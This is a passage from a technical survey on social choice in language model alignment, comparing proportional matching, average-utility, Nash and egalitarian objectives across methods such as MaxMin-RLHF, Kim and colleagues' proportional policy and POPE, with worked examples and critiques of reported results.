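Fairness lowers average utility less when people accept several answers. Suppose four voters approve {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d} and {b, c, d}. Spending the whole budget on project a gives the maximum average utility, 0.75, but the fourth voter gets nothing. The *conditional utilitarian rule* gives each voter a quarter of the budget and spends it on whichever of that voter's approved projects has the most support overall. Three voters' quarters go to project a, and the fourth voter's quarter is split equally among b, c and d. Average utility is then 92% of the maximum, and the fourth voter gets a utility of 0.25.

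When each person likes only one answer, the conditional utilitarian rule is the same as matching. Otherwise, it is a version of random dictatorship in which the chosen person breaks ties in other people's favour. A developer who wants proportional influence could therefore save some utility by asking people which answers they would accept, as well as which they like best. In Michorzewski and colleagues' simulations, the rule achieved more than 95% of the maximum utility in many settings.

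Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, also simulated random preferences, with between 3 and 20 people and as many outcomes. They tested a rule that maximises the product of everyone's utilities, which is closely related to matching. Depending on the numbers of people and outcomes, it achieved on average 88% to 98% of the maximum utility. The worst single case was just under 70%. Typical losses were far smaller than the worst-case bound suggests, but the simulated preferences were random, not drawn from real users.

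Random dictatorship can also leave some people with less utility than they could have had at no loss to anyone else. Adapting an example by Aziz and colleagues, suppose that five people accept {c, d}, {d}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, d}. The conditional utilitarian rule assigns each person's share of the probability to answers that person accepts, which gives a a probability of 0.2, b and c 0.1 each, and d 0.6. If the policy instead gives a with probability 0.3 and d with 0.7, the second person's utility rises by 0.1 and nobody's falls.

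*Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong, 2003) studies rules that choose a lottery over outcomes when people sort the outcomes into good and bad. The utilitarian rule is Pareto efficient and gives nobody a reason to misreport their preferences, but, as Aziz and colleagues recount, no rule can have both of these properties and also satisfy individual fair share.

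A policy that protects the worst-off can reward people for misreporting their preferences. Suppose one person accepts answers a and b, a second accepts only b, and a third accepts only c. The policy that does best for the worst-off gives b and c half the time each, so the first person's utility is 0.5. If that person claims to accept only a, the policy gives all three answers equally often, and the person's true utility rises to two thirds. A developer who protects people according to their reported preferences has to consider whether they will exaggerate.

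### Matching as a welfare function

So far, matching has looked like a sacrifice of welfare for the sake of fairness. In the 70/30 example, though, it also maximises the geometric mean of users' utilities, and this result extends to any number of answers. *Nash welfare*, which takes its name from John Nash's work on bargaining, is the product of people's utilities. Maximising this product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of those utilities, or, with groups of different sizes,

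W(π) = Σ_k p_k ln U_k,

where U_k is the utility of the users who favour answer k. If these users value only their favourite, U_k equals π(k), the probability that the policy gives it. Nash welfare is then

W(π) = Σ_k p_k ln π(k),

which is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. The matching policy minimises cross-entropy, so it maximises Nash welfare. Ordinary fine-tuning on representative answers involves no utilities at all, yet in this case it pursues a definite view of how to weigh one group's welfare against another's. Aziz and colleagues derive the same result for a polarised society, in which the Nash rule gives each camp a probability equal to its share of the population.

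The logarithm in Nash welfare gives a gain more weight when it goes to a group with low utility. At the matching policy in the 70/30 example, moving probability to A raises the majority's term at a rate of 0.7/0.7 = 1 and lowers the minority's at a rate of 0.3/0.3 = 1, so a move in either direction brings no improvement. Nash welfare is therefore highest at q = 0.7. Maximising average utility gives q = 1, and the *egalitarian* objective, which maximises the utility of the worst-off group, gives q = 0.5.

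Huang and colleagues' complaint that matching overlooks utility is therefore too strong in this case. Someone who prefers matching may agree with someone who prefers maximising about how satisfied each group is with each policy, and disagree only about how to combine the groups' satisfaction.

Each way of combining the groups' utilities can be reasonably defended. A user who did not know which group they would belong to and cared only about their expected utility would choose the highest average. Nash welfare suits people who think a group deserves influence in proportion to its size. The egalitarian objective suits cases where no group, however small, should do worse than necessary.

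The egalitarian objective loses a lot of average utility when the groups differ greatly in size. If 99% of users want A and 1% want B, its solution is still a coin flip, which gives an average utility of 0.50, compared with 0.98 for matching and 0.99 for maximising. Michorzewski and colleagues prove that with m projects the egalitarian rule guarantees only 1/m of the maximum. Aziz and colleagues point out that the rule treats a group with identical preferences as one person. They find this acceptable when a club has to offer every member some important training, but not when residents vote on a public budget.

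The welfare loss from fairness also depends on the welfare function. *Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare* (2020) examines the effect of fairness on egalitarian welfare instead of average utility. In the 70/30 example, matching lowers egalitarian welfare by 0.2, because the worst-off group gets 0.3 instead of the 0.5 it would get from a coin flip.

### A compromise answer

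We now add to the 70/30 example an answer C that nobody likes best but everybody values at 0.8. The *geometric mean* in the table is the exponential of W, so it ranks policies in the same order as Nash welfare.

| Policy | Utility of users who want A | Utility of users who want B | Average utility | Geometric mean | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching first choices | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.3 |
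| Coin flip between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Always C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.8 |

Always giving C is now best under all three welfare functions. No answer has an average utility above 0.8, so no policy does either. Neither the geometric mean nor the utility of the worst-off group can exceed the average, so 0.8 is the upper limit for them too.

Matching first choices never gives C, because C's target share is zero. Average utility stays at 0.58, and everybody would be better off with C. The minority loses more than the majority, since its first choice gets 30% of the probability and its utility is 0.3 instead of 0.8. A target made of first choices contains no information about what else a minority would accept, which weakens the common argument that matching protects minorities.

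The compromise has to be good enough, however. If everyone values C at 0.6, the welfare functions disagree again:

- The average utility objective always gives A, for an average of 0.70.
- Nash welfare is highest when the policy gives A 25% of the time and C 75%, with utilities of 0.7 for the majority and 0.45 for the minority.
- The egalitarian objective always gives C, so both groups get 0.6.

Under matching, the majority also gets 0.7, but the minority gets only 0.3. Matching no longer maximises Nash welfare. The two policies coincide in this example only if C is worth 0.5 or less. If C is worth more, a developer who wants the benefits of Nash welfare has to optimise it directly.

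A developer who aims for average utility can also fail to get the compromise. Suppose C again has a utility of 0.8 and annotators always pick the answer they prefer. A wins 70% of its comparisons with each of B and C, so both RLHF with a very small λ and NLHF would always give A. The average utility of either policy would be 0.1 below the maximum.

### Learning each group's rewards

To optimise Nash welfare or the egalitarian objective, a developer needs to know each group's utilities. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) shows how fitting a single reward to pooled comparisons loses this information. In its example, half the population gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. The pooled comparisons come out even, as in the earlier example with these two rankings, so a single reward model cannot identify B as the compromise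 and might leave half the population with nothing. If the developer records which group made each comparison and learns a reward for each group, either objective can select B, which gives both groups 0.5.

The example shows the value of keeping the groups apart, but it is weaker support for the compromise. The matching policy, which gives A and C half the time each, also has an expected utility of 0.5 for both groups, so it is no worse than B unless people dislike the uncertainty or the model has to settle on one answer. In the previous example, C was better than a coin flip because everyone valued it at more than 0.5.

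Zhong and colleagues' method learns a reward for each group, which they call a party. It assumes these rewards depend on a small set of shared features, so comparisons from one party also help to estimate the others' rewards. The method then chooses a policy pessimistically, using low estimates of rewards that the data leave uncertain. This keeps the policy away from answers that look good only because few people have compared them.

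Zhong and colleagues prove bounds on how far the policy can fall short of the best one when the developer uses average utility, Nash welfare or the egalitarian objective. For preferences that run in cycles, which no reward can represent, they look for the same kind of policy as NLHF.

Their guarantees assume that the developer knows each annotator's party and that annotators answer honestly. Someone also has to decide in advance which parties to recognise and how much each counts. Zhong and colleagues cite later work by Kleine Buening and others showing that such methods, including their own, can reward annotators for misreporting their preferences.

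### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the egalitarian objective without requiring data on who belongs to which group. Starting with several reward models, the method assigns each person to the model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In each round of training the language model, it then finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that reward, with the usual penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

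Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their egalitarian objective with a theorem about RLHF with one reward. The theorem gives a lower bound on how much less reward a group gets from the pooled policy than from a policy trained for that group alone. The bound rises as the group gets smaller and as its preferences become more unusual. They call this an impossibility result, but their own method does not remove the underlying conflict and only changes how the shortfall is divided among groups. If two groups want different answers and no compromise exists, any single policy gives at least one group less reward than its own policy would.

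They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users, trained one reward model on both, and varied the groups' sizes. With equal groups, the model correctly predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy was 72% for the first group and 42% for the second, which is worse than chance.

An average over users would hide this failure. Weighted by group size in the training data, overall accuracy is about 69% in both cases, because the majority's gain offsets the collapse in the minority's accuracy.

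The trained policies followed the same pattern. GPT-4 compared their replies to 50 prompts with those of the original 7-billion-parameter model, judging from each group's point of view. With a ten-to-one majority in the training data, the single-reward policies won between 54% and 56% of comparisons for the majority on three datasets, but only 45% or 46% for the minority. The egalitarian policies won between 55.6% and 60% for the minority without noticeably harming the majority, for whom they won between 54.5% and 58%.

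Despite this success, the egalitarian objective can lower the majority's utility when no answer suits both groups. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, 80% of the simulated users preferred positive replies and 20% preferred short ones. The single-reward policy wrote positive replies that were too long, while the egalitarian policy wrote replies that were short and positive. The majority cared little about length and the minority cared little about sentiment, so a short, positive reply was a good compromise, like answer C. In the 70/30 example without C, the same objective would cut the majority's utility from 1 to 0.5.

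*MPO* (2025) relates the egalitarian objective to another common method, maximising a weighted sum of several rewards. The egalitarian policy maximises this sum if an opponent chooses the weights to make the best achievable sum as low as possible. In the 70/30 example, the opponent would weight the groups equally. Every policy would then have a weighted sum of 0.5, but the coin flip is the only one whose sum the opponent couldn't lower by changing the weights.

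### Deciding whose feedback to collect

Welfare functions can also guide decisions before training starts. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who uses AI models to predict which replies particular people would prefer. The predictions are cheap but more accurate for some people than for others. The developer can afford to replace a limited number of them with real human judgements and must decide whose to collect.

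Here, a person's utility is 1 minus the average squared error of the training labels for that person, so it measures how accurate the labels are. Human labels have no error. The developer maximises a weighted sum of transformed utilities, and the parameter ρ controls concern for people whose labels are poor. At ρ = 1 the sum is a weighted average of utilities. At ρ = 0 it uses their logarithms, as Nash welfare does, and as ρ becomes very negative it approaches the egalitarian objective.

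Maximising the plain average can neglect a group for almost no benefit. Ding and colleagues prove that in some cases the budget could give a group perfect labels, but every allocation that maximises the average leaves that group's utility close to zero. Suppose two people each have ten comparisons and the developer can buy ten human labels. The AI labels have an average squared error of 0.90 for the first person and 0.91 for the second. Each human label raises the average slightly more if it goes to the second person, so the average is highest when that person gets all ten. The second person then has a utility of 1 and the first has 0.10, for an average of 0.55. Giving them five labels each would leave both with a utility of about 0.55 and lower the average by only 0.0025.

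Being small does not put a group at a disadvantage here, because each human label improves the data for only one person, so everyone competes for labels on equal terms. In MaxMin-RLHF's experiments, by contrast, the larger group dominated because both groups shared one reward model.

Ding and colleagues offer two remedies. If the budget can meet every group's minimum requirement, some set of group weights produces an allocation that does so. The developer can also lower ρ. At ρ = −5, which they tested, an equally useful label counts about four times as much for someone with a utility of 0.6 as for someone at 0.9. But if ρ is low enough and the egalitarian allocation is unique, that allocation is selected whatever the weights are, so the developer can no longer give a chosen group priority.

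The experiments used "human" labels for 20% of comparisons and gave extra weight to a target group and to people with poor labels. Policies trained with DPO closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive accuracy between training entirely on AI labels and training entirely on correct ones. The "human" labels came from existing datasets, and the preferences used to train the policies were synthetic. The experiments measured how well the policies predicted people's choices, not how satisfied people were with the replies.

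## Methods that aim at both objectives

A developer who knew the target distribution and everyone's utilities could combine the two objectives easily. Suppose the policy must have a proportionality level of at least a, so that every response gets at least a times its target share. This requirement takes up a total probability of a, and average utility is highest if the remaining 1 − a goes to the response with the highest average utility. The best compromise therefore matches the population with probability a and otherwise gives that response. In the 70/30 example with a = 0.5, this policy gives A 85% of the time and has an average utility of 0.64, halfway between 0.58 for matching and 0.70 for maximising.

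Real developers know neither the shares nor the utilities. They usually have pairwise comparisons, which Kim and colleagues use, or records of upvoted replies, which Huang and colleagues use.

### Limits on first-choice shares

Kim and colleagues, who presented their method at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, want to match first-choice shares without knowing who made which comparison. Pairwise rates don't determine those shares, as an earlier example showed. Their own example has two populations:

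- In one, a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, A, C and a third rank them C, A, B.
- In the other, two thirds rank them A, B, C and a third rank them C, B, A.

In both populations, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C and two thirds prefer B to C. But in one population, each option is the first choice of a third of people, while in the other, A is the first choice of two thirds, B of no one and C of a third.

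The rates do set an upper limit on each share, however. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to each alternative, so the share who rank it first can't exceed the share who prefer it in its worst pairing:

u(y) = min P(y ≻ z), over all other responses z.

Here u is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for each of B and C. The limits add up to more than 1, so the method divides each by their sum:

π(y) = u(y) / Σ_z u(z).

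This policy gives A 50% of the time and B and C 25% each. Its proportionality level α is 0.75 in both populations, and no policy can exceed 0.75 in both. A policy with level α in both populations must give each response at least α times its share in each, which requires a total probability of at least α(2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3). That total exceeds 1 if α is above 0.75.

In general, α is at least 1/Σu, because u(y) is never below the true share. A developer can calculate this lower bound from the comparisons before training a policy. With two responses, the limits u(y) add up to 1, so the method matches the population exactly.

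The guarantee protects people against getting too little of their favourite response, but the policy can still give other responses far too often. For the 100 residents asked about closing a high street to cars, u is 0.45 for "yes", 0.55 for "it depends" and 0.35 for "no". The policy gives these responses 33%, 41% and 26% of the time, so α is 0.74. But only 20% of residents rank "it depends" first, so the policy gives it about twice its proportional share.

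The comparisons are least informative when people split evenly on every pair. With m responses, each u is then ½, the policy is uniform and the guarantee is 2/m. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee more than this for every population. Any policy gives some response a probability of at most 1/m, and half the population might rank that response first while the other half ranks it last.

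The paper's own method always achieves at least 2/m. The win rates of two responses against each other can't add up to more than 1, so their limits can't either, and all m limits add up to at most m/2. No method based on pairwise win rates can guarantee more across all populations, but with 20 responses the guarantee is only 0.1.

Kim and colleagues relate their policy to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, which looks for a weighted set of reward functions that reproduces the pairwise rates. Many sets fit the same rates, and the limits u give a principled way to choose a policy without deciding which set is correct.

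### From proportional to majority choice

No rule can always choose a Condorcet winner and also guarantee every response a positive fraction of its first-choice share. The 70/30 example proves this with only two responses. A is the Condorcet winner, so the rule must always give A, and the 30% who prefer B never get it. Collecting everyone's complete rankings would not help, because with two responses the comparison already reveals everything about people's rankings.

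Kim and colleagues therefore let the developer choose a point between the two aims:

π(y) = u(y) exp(c·u(y)) / Σ_z u(z) exp(c·u(z)).

Setting the concentration parameter c (β in the paper) to zero gives the proportional policy. As c grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the largest u. If there is a Condorcet winner, its u is above ½ and every other response's is below ½, so with a large enough c the policy chooses the Condorcet winner almost every time.

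The table shows the effect in the 70/30 example.

| c | Probability of A | α | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 1 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 78% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.03 | 0.70 |

(RLHF with a uniform reference policy and a regularisation weight λ of about 0.3 gives the same policy as c = 5.)

The same c has much less effect when the population is almost evenly split. At c = 5, a response that 51% of people prefer gets a probability of only 53%. The method can therefore follow clear majorities while avoiding preference collapse on close questions.

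A developer who wants a Condorcet winner to have a probability of at least t can make sure of it by choosing

c ≥ ln[(m − 1)t / (1 − t)] / (u − ½),

where u is the winner's own limit. With ten responses, u = 0.6 and t = 0.9, this gives a c of about 44. Kim and colleagues print a version with an extra 2 in the denominator inside the logarithm, which makes the required c too small. Suppose one of three responses beats each of the others by 51% to 49%, and the others tie. Their version implies that c = 0 is enough to give the winner a probability of 50%, but it actually gets 0.51/(0.51 + 0.49 + 0.49), or 34%.

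A simple mixture of two policies can achieve a better compromise than this formula. Among the 100 residents, c = 5 gives "it depends" a probability of 58%, with an α of 0.39. Mixing the c = 0 policy with one that always gives "it depends" can keep the same α and raise that probability to 69%. The formula has the advantage of changing the policy gradually when opinion changes gradually. If another response took the lead, the mixture would suddenly move all of its extra probability to that response.

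### Majority support is not average utility

Increasing c raises average utility in the 70/30 example because everyone cares equally strongly. In the earlier variation where the 70% care only mildly, B has the higher average utility, but the comparisons stay the same, and so does u. Increasing c from 0 to 5 then raises the win rate, but it lowers average utility from 0.47 to 0.43 and moves the policy further from the population's shares.

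The method can also do better than exact matching by accident. In the earlier example with a compromise answer C, everybody values C at 0.8 but nobody ranks it first. C beats B in 70% of comparisons and A in 30%, so its u is 0.3. At c = 0 the policy gives A 54% of the time and B and C 23% each. People who want A get a utility of 0.72, compared with 0.70 under exact matching, and people who want B get 0.42 instead of 0.30. The method gives C a share because the comparisons don't show that nobody ranks it first, and this error benefits both groups. But increasing c moves the policy towards always giving A instead of C, as RLHF with a very small λ and NLHF would.

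### Tests on films and language models

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on film recommendations, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. They drew 100,000 comparisons, trained each method on them and repeated this 50 times. They measured win rate against a policy that picks films uniformly at random.

| Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional policy (c = 0) | 0.599 | 0.487 |
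| Very large c | 0.778 | 0 |
| RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| NLHF | 0.771 | 0 |

The limits u averaged 0.189 over the 20 films, which guarantees an α of at least about 0.26. The measured α was almost twice that.

These results use win rate against uniformly random films as a proxy for utility, which favours RLHF. A policy's win rate on this measure is the average Borda score of the films it recommends, and RLHF without regularisation maximises that score by construction. The results show how much proportionality lowers the Borda score, but not how much less people would have enjoyed the films. MovieLens users rate films with stars, so the average rating of the recommended films would have been a closer measure of satisfaction.

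A language model can produce too many replies for anyone to calculate u for each one, so Kim and colleagues estimate it. They first train a selector, which takes a prompt and a reply and predicts the rival reply that would do best against it. The estimated u is the reply's chance of beating that rival. They then train the policy towards the probabilities that the formula gives. The same network serves as selector and policy, with a different input format for each, and both training phases include a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Kim and colleagues report that the method needs about as much computing as RLHF and more than DPO.

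They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on two datasets. The first had ten questions about favourite colours, ten colours as possible answers and 1,000 simulated people. The second was Alpaca-GPT4, a set of 52,000 instructions, for which GPT-4.1 wrote replies to suit two groups. In one version, 80% of the simulated population wanted replies that a primary school pupil could understand and 20% wanted replies for a PhD student. In the other, 80% wanted friendly replies and 20% wanted unfriendly ones. Each cell in the table gives the win rate against the original model, followed by α.

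| Method | Colours | Expertise | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0.616 / 0.088 | 0.761 / 0.143 | 0.840 / 0.501 |
| c = 0.0001 | 0.688 / 0.024 | 0.761 / 0.142 | 0.843 / 0.420 |
| c = 0.01 | 0.696 / 0.018 | 0.763 / 0.139 | 0.843 / 0.364 |
| c = 1 | 0.843 / 0.0003 | 0.764 / 0.127 | 0.853 / 0.364 |
| DPO | 0.857 / 0.0000 | 0.770 / 0.132 | 0.848 / 0.379 |

Kim and colleagues conclude from the colour results that c controls the trade-off effectively. The win rate rises as α falls, but c cannot have caused most of the fall in α. Because u lies between 0 and 1, raising c from 0 to 0.0001 changes the odds between any two colours by at most 0.01%, yet the measured α fell by almost three quarters. According to the formula, raising c to 1 can reduce α by a factor of at most e (about 2.7), but the measured α fell by a factor of around 300. Errors in the estimates of u or random differences between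 training runs might explain the discrepancies.

The proportional policy also did badly in absolute terms. A model that named all ten colours equally often would have an α of at least 0.1, whatever the population's tastes, but the trained model's α was 0.088.

On Alpaca-GPT4 the trade-off was weak, and α was again much lower than the theory predicts. With two kinds of reply, the method should match the population exactly at c = 0, giving an α of 1, but the trained models had values of 0.14 and 0.50. If the minority was the underserved group in the expertise test, as seems likely, it got the kind of reply it preferred about 3% of the time instead of 20%. In both versions, DPO had a slightly higher α than the method had at c = 1, although DPO is not designed to be proportional.

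Kim and colleagues attribute the weak trade-off to noise from GPT-4.1, which they used to classify the trained models' replies. Random classification errors would usually make the minority's replies look more common than they were, so such errors don't explain the low α. The reported style win rates are all between 84% and 85%, but no policy can have a win rate above 80% if 20% of people prefer unfriendly replies and ties count as half a win.

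The theory behind the method is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it works in a language model. Kim and colleagues call their language model results initial evidence of scalability and say that measuring α for such models remains an open problem. A developer using the method would need to sample replies and check the proportions, since c does not reliably predict them.

### Resistance to strategic answers

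People who know how a developer will use their comparisons might misreport their preferences to get more of what they want. Kim and colleagues give an example for the Borda rule that also applies to unregularised RLHF. Suppose 30% of people rank three responses A, B, C, 45% rank them B, A, C and 25% rank them C, A, B. A has the highest Borda score, so RLHF always gives A. If the 45% pretend to rank A last, B has the highest score and RLHF always gives B, their favourite.

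The same lie has much less effect on the proportional policy. With honest answers, the limit u is 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.25 for C, so B gets a probability of 36%. The lie lowers A's limit to 0.30 because A now loses most of its comparisons with C. The limits then add up to 1, so B gets 45%, which is its true share.

Lying has a limited effect because a group that already ranks its favourite response first cannot raise that response's u. It can only lower the u of each other response, and only down to the share of people who honestly rank that other response first. If the group is a share w of the population, its favourite's probability is therefore at most u/(u + 1 − w), which never exceeds (1 + w)/2. In the example, the first bound is 0.45, so the group could not have gained more with a different lie.

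NLHF can be far easier to manipulate. Kim and colleagues construct a population with three groups of almost equal size in which one group can make NLHF give its favourite response nearly all the time by misreporting how it ranks the other two.

In the film test, one group gained an average of 0.061 in probability by lying under RLHF, 0.012 under NLHF and 0.0009 under the adjustable policy at c = 1. The adjustable policy was harder to manipulate than RLHF and NLHF for values of c up to 10. Stronger concentration brings back the incentive to lie, because a small change in the reported preferences can again decide which response gets most of the probability.

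Random dictatorship removes the incentive to manipulate, because only people's first choices count. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that, if models' effects on people combine linearly, a single model can reproduce the average effect of a random dictatorship. It also proves that the distortion of a random dictatorship can be arbitrarily large. Kim and colleagues' policy may have the same problem, because their bound on manipulation does not cover average utility.

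### Upvotes plus entropy

Huang and colleagues start from feedback on individual replies. Their method, Pluralistic Off-Policy Evaluation (POPE), adds a reward for upvotes, which they call collaborative utility, to a reward for diversity. If η(y) is the feedback on response y, the objective over a fixed list of responses is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) η(y) − Σ_y π(y) ln π(y).

The first sum is the expected feedback, and the second term is the policy's entropy. (The paper's definition of the diversity reward omits the minus sign, which would reward concentration instead of spread, but its estimator includes it.)

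Huang and colleagues are wrong to claim that maximising the upvote reward alone matches the policy to the distribution of feedback. If every user in the 70/30 example upvotes their favourite, η is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Moving one percentage point of probability from B to A then always raises expected feedback by 0.004, so maximising the reward pushes the probability of A past 70%. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a theoretical paper in which population growth favours probability matching, also notes that maximising a learned reward does not necessarily produce it.

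Adding the entropy term makes POPE's best policy proportional to exp(η(y)). Xiao and colleagues use a regulariser of the same form, but they add entropy to Bradley-Terry rewards. Those rewards differ by ln(7/3), or 0.85, which produces a 70/30 policy. The upvote rates differ by only 0.4, so POPE's best policy gives A 60% of the time. In this example, POPE does worse than matching on both objectives, with an average utility of 0.54 compared with 0.58, and a total variation from the target of 0.10 compared with zero.

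A developer could correct this example by giving upvotes more weight, but the right weight depends on how divided people are. The table shows the probability of the more popular answer for two populations.

| Weight on upvotes | 70% prefer A | 90% prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69% |
| 2.12 | 70% | 85% |
| 2.75 | 75% | 90% |
| 10 | 98% | 99.97% |

No single weight matches both populations. The entropy term always rewards a more uniform policy, even when nearly everyone wants the same answer. The scale of the feedback matters as much as the weight. If η were the number of upvotes from 100 users instead of the proportion, the gap in the 70/30 example would be 40 and the policy would almost always give A.

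### Learning from logged replies

POPE uses feedback on logged replies written by people or other models, so users do not need to judge the new model's replies. It corrects for how often the new policy would produce each logged reply through *inverse propensity weighting*, which multiplies the feedback on that reply by the new policy's probability of giving it divided by the old policy's.

Suppose the old policy gave A and B equally often, and the new one would give A 90% of the time. Each logged A has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each logged B 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With upvote rates of 0.7 and 0.3, the estimated upvote rate for the new policy is ½(1.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.66, which is correct. The estimate becomes unreliable when the new policy often gives replies that the old one rarely gave, because a few users' votes then have very large weights.

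Long replies make this problem severe. If a new model makes each token in a 100-token reply 10% more probable than the old model did, the reply's weight is 1.1 to the power of 100, or about 13,800. Huang and colleagues avoid this by replacing a reply's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which reduces the weight here to 1.1. The result is far more stable, but it is no longer an estimate of the feedback that the new model would receive.

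The change also alters what the diversity term does. Raising one reply's true probability lowers others because probabilities add up to 1, but geometric means don't have this constraint. In the gradient that Huang and colleagues derive, the push on a logged reply's probability stops when its geometric mean reaches exp(η − 1), which is 0.37 for a reply with no upvotes, whatever happens to the other replies. Language models rarely predict human-written reviews that well, so training would raise the probability of nearly every logged review, with a stronger push for upvoted ones. In practice POPE probably works much like weighted supervised fine-tuning on all the reviews.

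The paper also claims a theoretical guarantee that does not hold as stated. The abstract describes a lower bound on the estimator's variance, but the theorem gives a lower bound on its value, and even that can fail. Suppose the log contains responses A and B, and only A has an upvote. The old policy gave each response half the time, and the new one gives A 90% of the time. By the paper's definitions, the feedback part of the estimate is 1 and the supposed lower bound on it is 1.8, while the diversity parts are identical. The error does not invalidate the experiments, but the theorem provides no assurance about the values reported in them.

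### POPE's results

Huang and colleagues trained models on Reddit film reviews, then tested them on these and on Amazon reviews of films, music and video games. Their helpfulness score measures how similar in meaning a model's reply is to human reviews, with more weight on reviews that got more votes. The table compares the original models with the versions trained with POPE.

| Model | Amazon films | Reddit films | Amazon music | Amazon video games |
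|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 29.17 → 25.54 | 23.77 → 23.19 | 36.86 → 33.78 | 34.92 → 32.45 |
| Qwen 3 | 26.71 → 28.74 | 25.42 → 25.10 | 32.49 → 34.21 | 29.58 → 31.57 |
| Phi-3.5 | 25.89 → 29.52 | 23.10 → 24.83 | 38.92 → 41.51 | 35.40 → 38.27 |

The clearest gains were with Phi-3.5. Helpfulness rose on all four datasets. Relevance, the similarity between the reply and the prompt, rose on three and was almost unchanged on Reddit. The replies also had more varied wording. But with Llama 3, helpfulness fell on every dataset.

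The paper's text misreports the Llama 3 results on Amazon films. It says POPE "increases" helpfulness from 29.17 to 25.54 and relevance from 57.71 to 48.38, but both are large falls. It also calls a fall in the share of distinct words, from 14.35 to 14.08, a boost to diversity. It gives the estimated policy value as 0.4321, which is the results table's figure for Amazon music. The table's figure for Amazon films is 0.4008.

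Another apparent error makes POPE look worse. On Amazon films, the DPO results for Qwen 3 closely resemble those of the original Phi-3.5, and those for Phi-3.5 closely resemble those of the original Qwen 3. Since DPO barely changed either model's replies by these measures on the other datasets, the two sets of results were probably swapped. Correcting this would put POPE ahead of DPO on relevance for Qwen 3, where it now appears to be well behind.

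POPE's most consistent effect was to make the wording more varied. Across three models and four datasets, the share of distinct word pairs rose in all 12 comparisons with the original models, while helpfulness rose in only 7. More varied wording does not show that the replies express more opinions, or express them in the right proportions. Coverage, the share of human reviews that at least one generated reply closely resembles, is better evidence of the range of opinions, but it does not measure how often each opinion appears. Huang and colleagues report that POPE's coverage was roughly 10% to 20% higher than that of the other training methods.

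The estimated policy value is weaker evidence because POPE trains the model to increase it. The value also combines feedback with diversity. For Llama 3 on Reddit, it rose from 0.42 to 0.85 while helpfulness fell slightly. The paper claims that POPE had the highest value in every test on music and video games, but for Qwen 3 on music, POPE scored 0.4175, below the original model's 0.4248.

Huang and colleagues also ran a controlled test on 500 prompts, with reference replies that GPT-4o wrote in several styles. POPE beat the original model by 3.8% on similarity to the references, 9.5% on coverage and 1.1% on "distributional alignment". Distributional alignment here is the normalised entropy discussed earlier, so the 1.1% gain means the replies resembled the references more evenly. It does not measure how closely the replies matched anyone's preferences.

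The choice of baselines makes it harder to attribute POPE's gains to its formula. Supervised fine-tuning used only the most upvoted reply to each prompt, and DPO used only the most and least upvoted, whereas POPE could learn from all of them. Fine-tuning on every reply, weighted by upvotes, would have been a fairer comparison.

One of the paper's examples shows how a reply can seem richer without being more useful. For a prompt requesting a review of a box set of the sixth season of *SpongeBob SquarePants*, Huang and colleagues praise the POPE model's reply as more complete and informative than the others. But the reply says the set includes the show's pilot, which belongs to the first season, and lists a 2015 cinema film as an episode released in 2016.

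## Serving different answers to different users, or several answers at once

The trade-offs calculated so far assume that each user gets one response, drawn from the same policy for everyone. In the 70/30 example, a user who wants B gets A because the model has no information about who is asking and offers only one answer. A developer can relax these assumptions by giving different users different answers, by offering several answers and letting the user pick, or by having the model write one reply that covers several views. Each approach can reduce, and sometimes remove, the conflict between matching preferences and maximising average utility.

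### Conditioning on the user

Suppose half of a model's users want A and half want B, and as before each user gets a utility of 1 from the answer they want and 0 from the other. A policy that gives everyone A with probability q has an average utility of 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 whatever q is. If the model can tell the two groups apart, it can give each group the answer it wants, which raises the average utility to 1. It also matches the population exactly, because each answer makes up half of its replies. The same works in the 70/30 example, where A would make up 70% of the replies.

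This depends on each group being unanimous. Suppose instead that two thirds of users belong to a group in which 90% want A, and the rest belong to a group in which 30% do. The population still splits 70/30. Giving each group its majority answer has an average utility of 0.83, and matching each group's shares has 0.74, so the conflict shrinks from 0.12 to 0.09 but remains. The maximising policy now gives A in 67% of its replies. Someone who checked only the overall frequencies would mistake it for a nearly perfect matching policy, although the minority within each group never gets its answer.

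Some groupings don't raise average utility. If one half of the population prefers A by 90% to 10% and the other half is evenly split, no answer is better than A for either half, so the best average stays at 0.70. Information about a user raises the achievable average only when it changes which answer is best for that user.

### One policy for many overlapping groups

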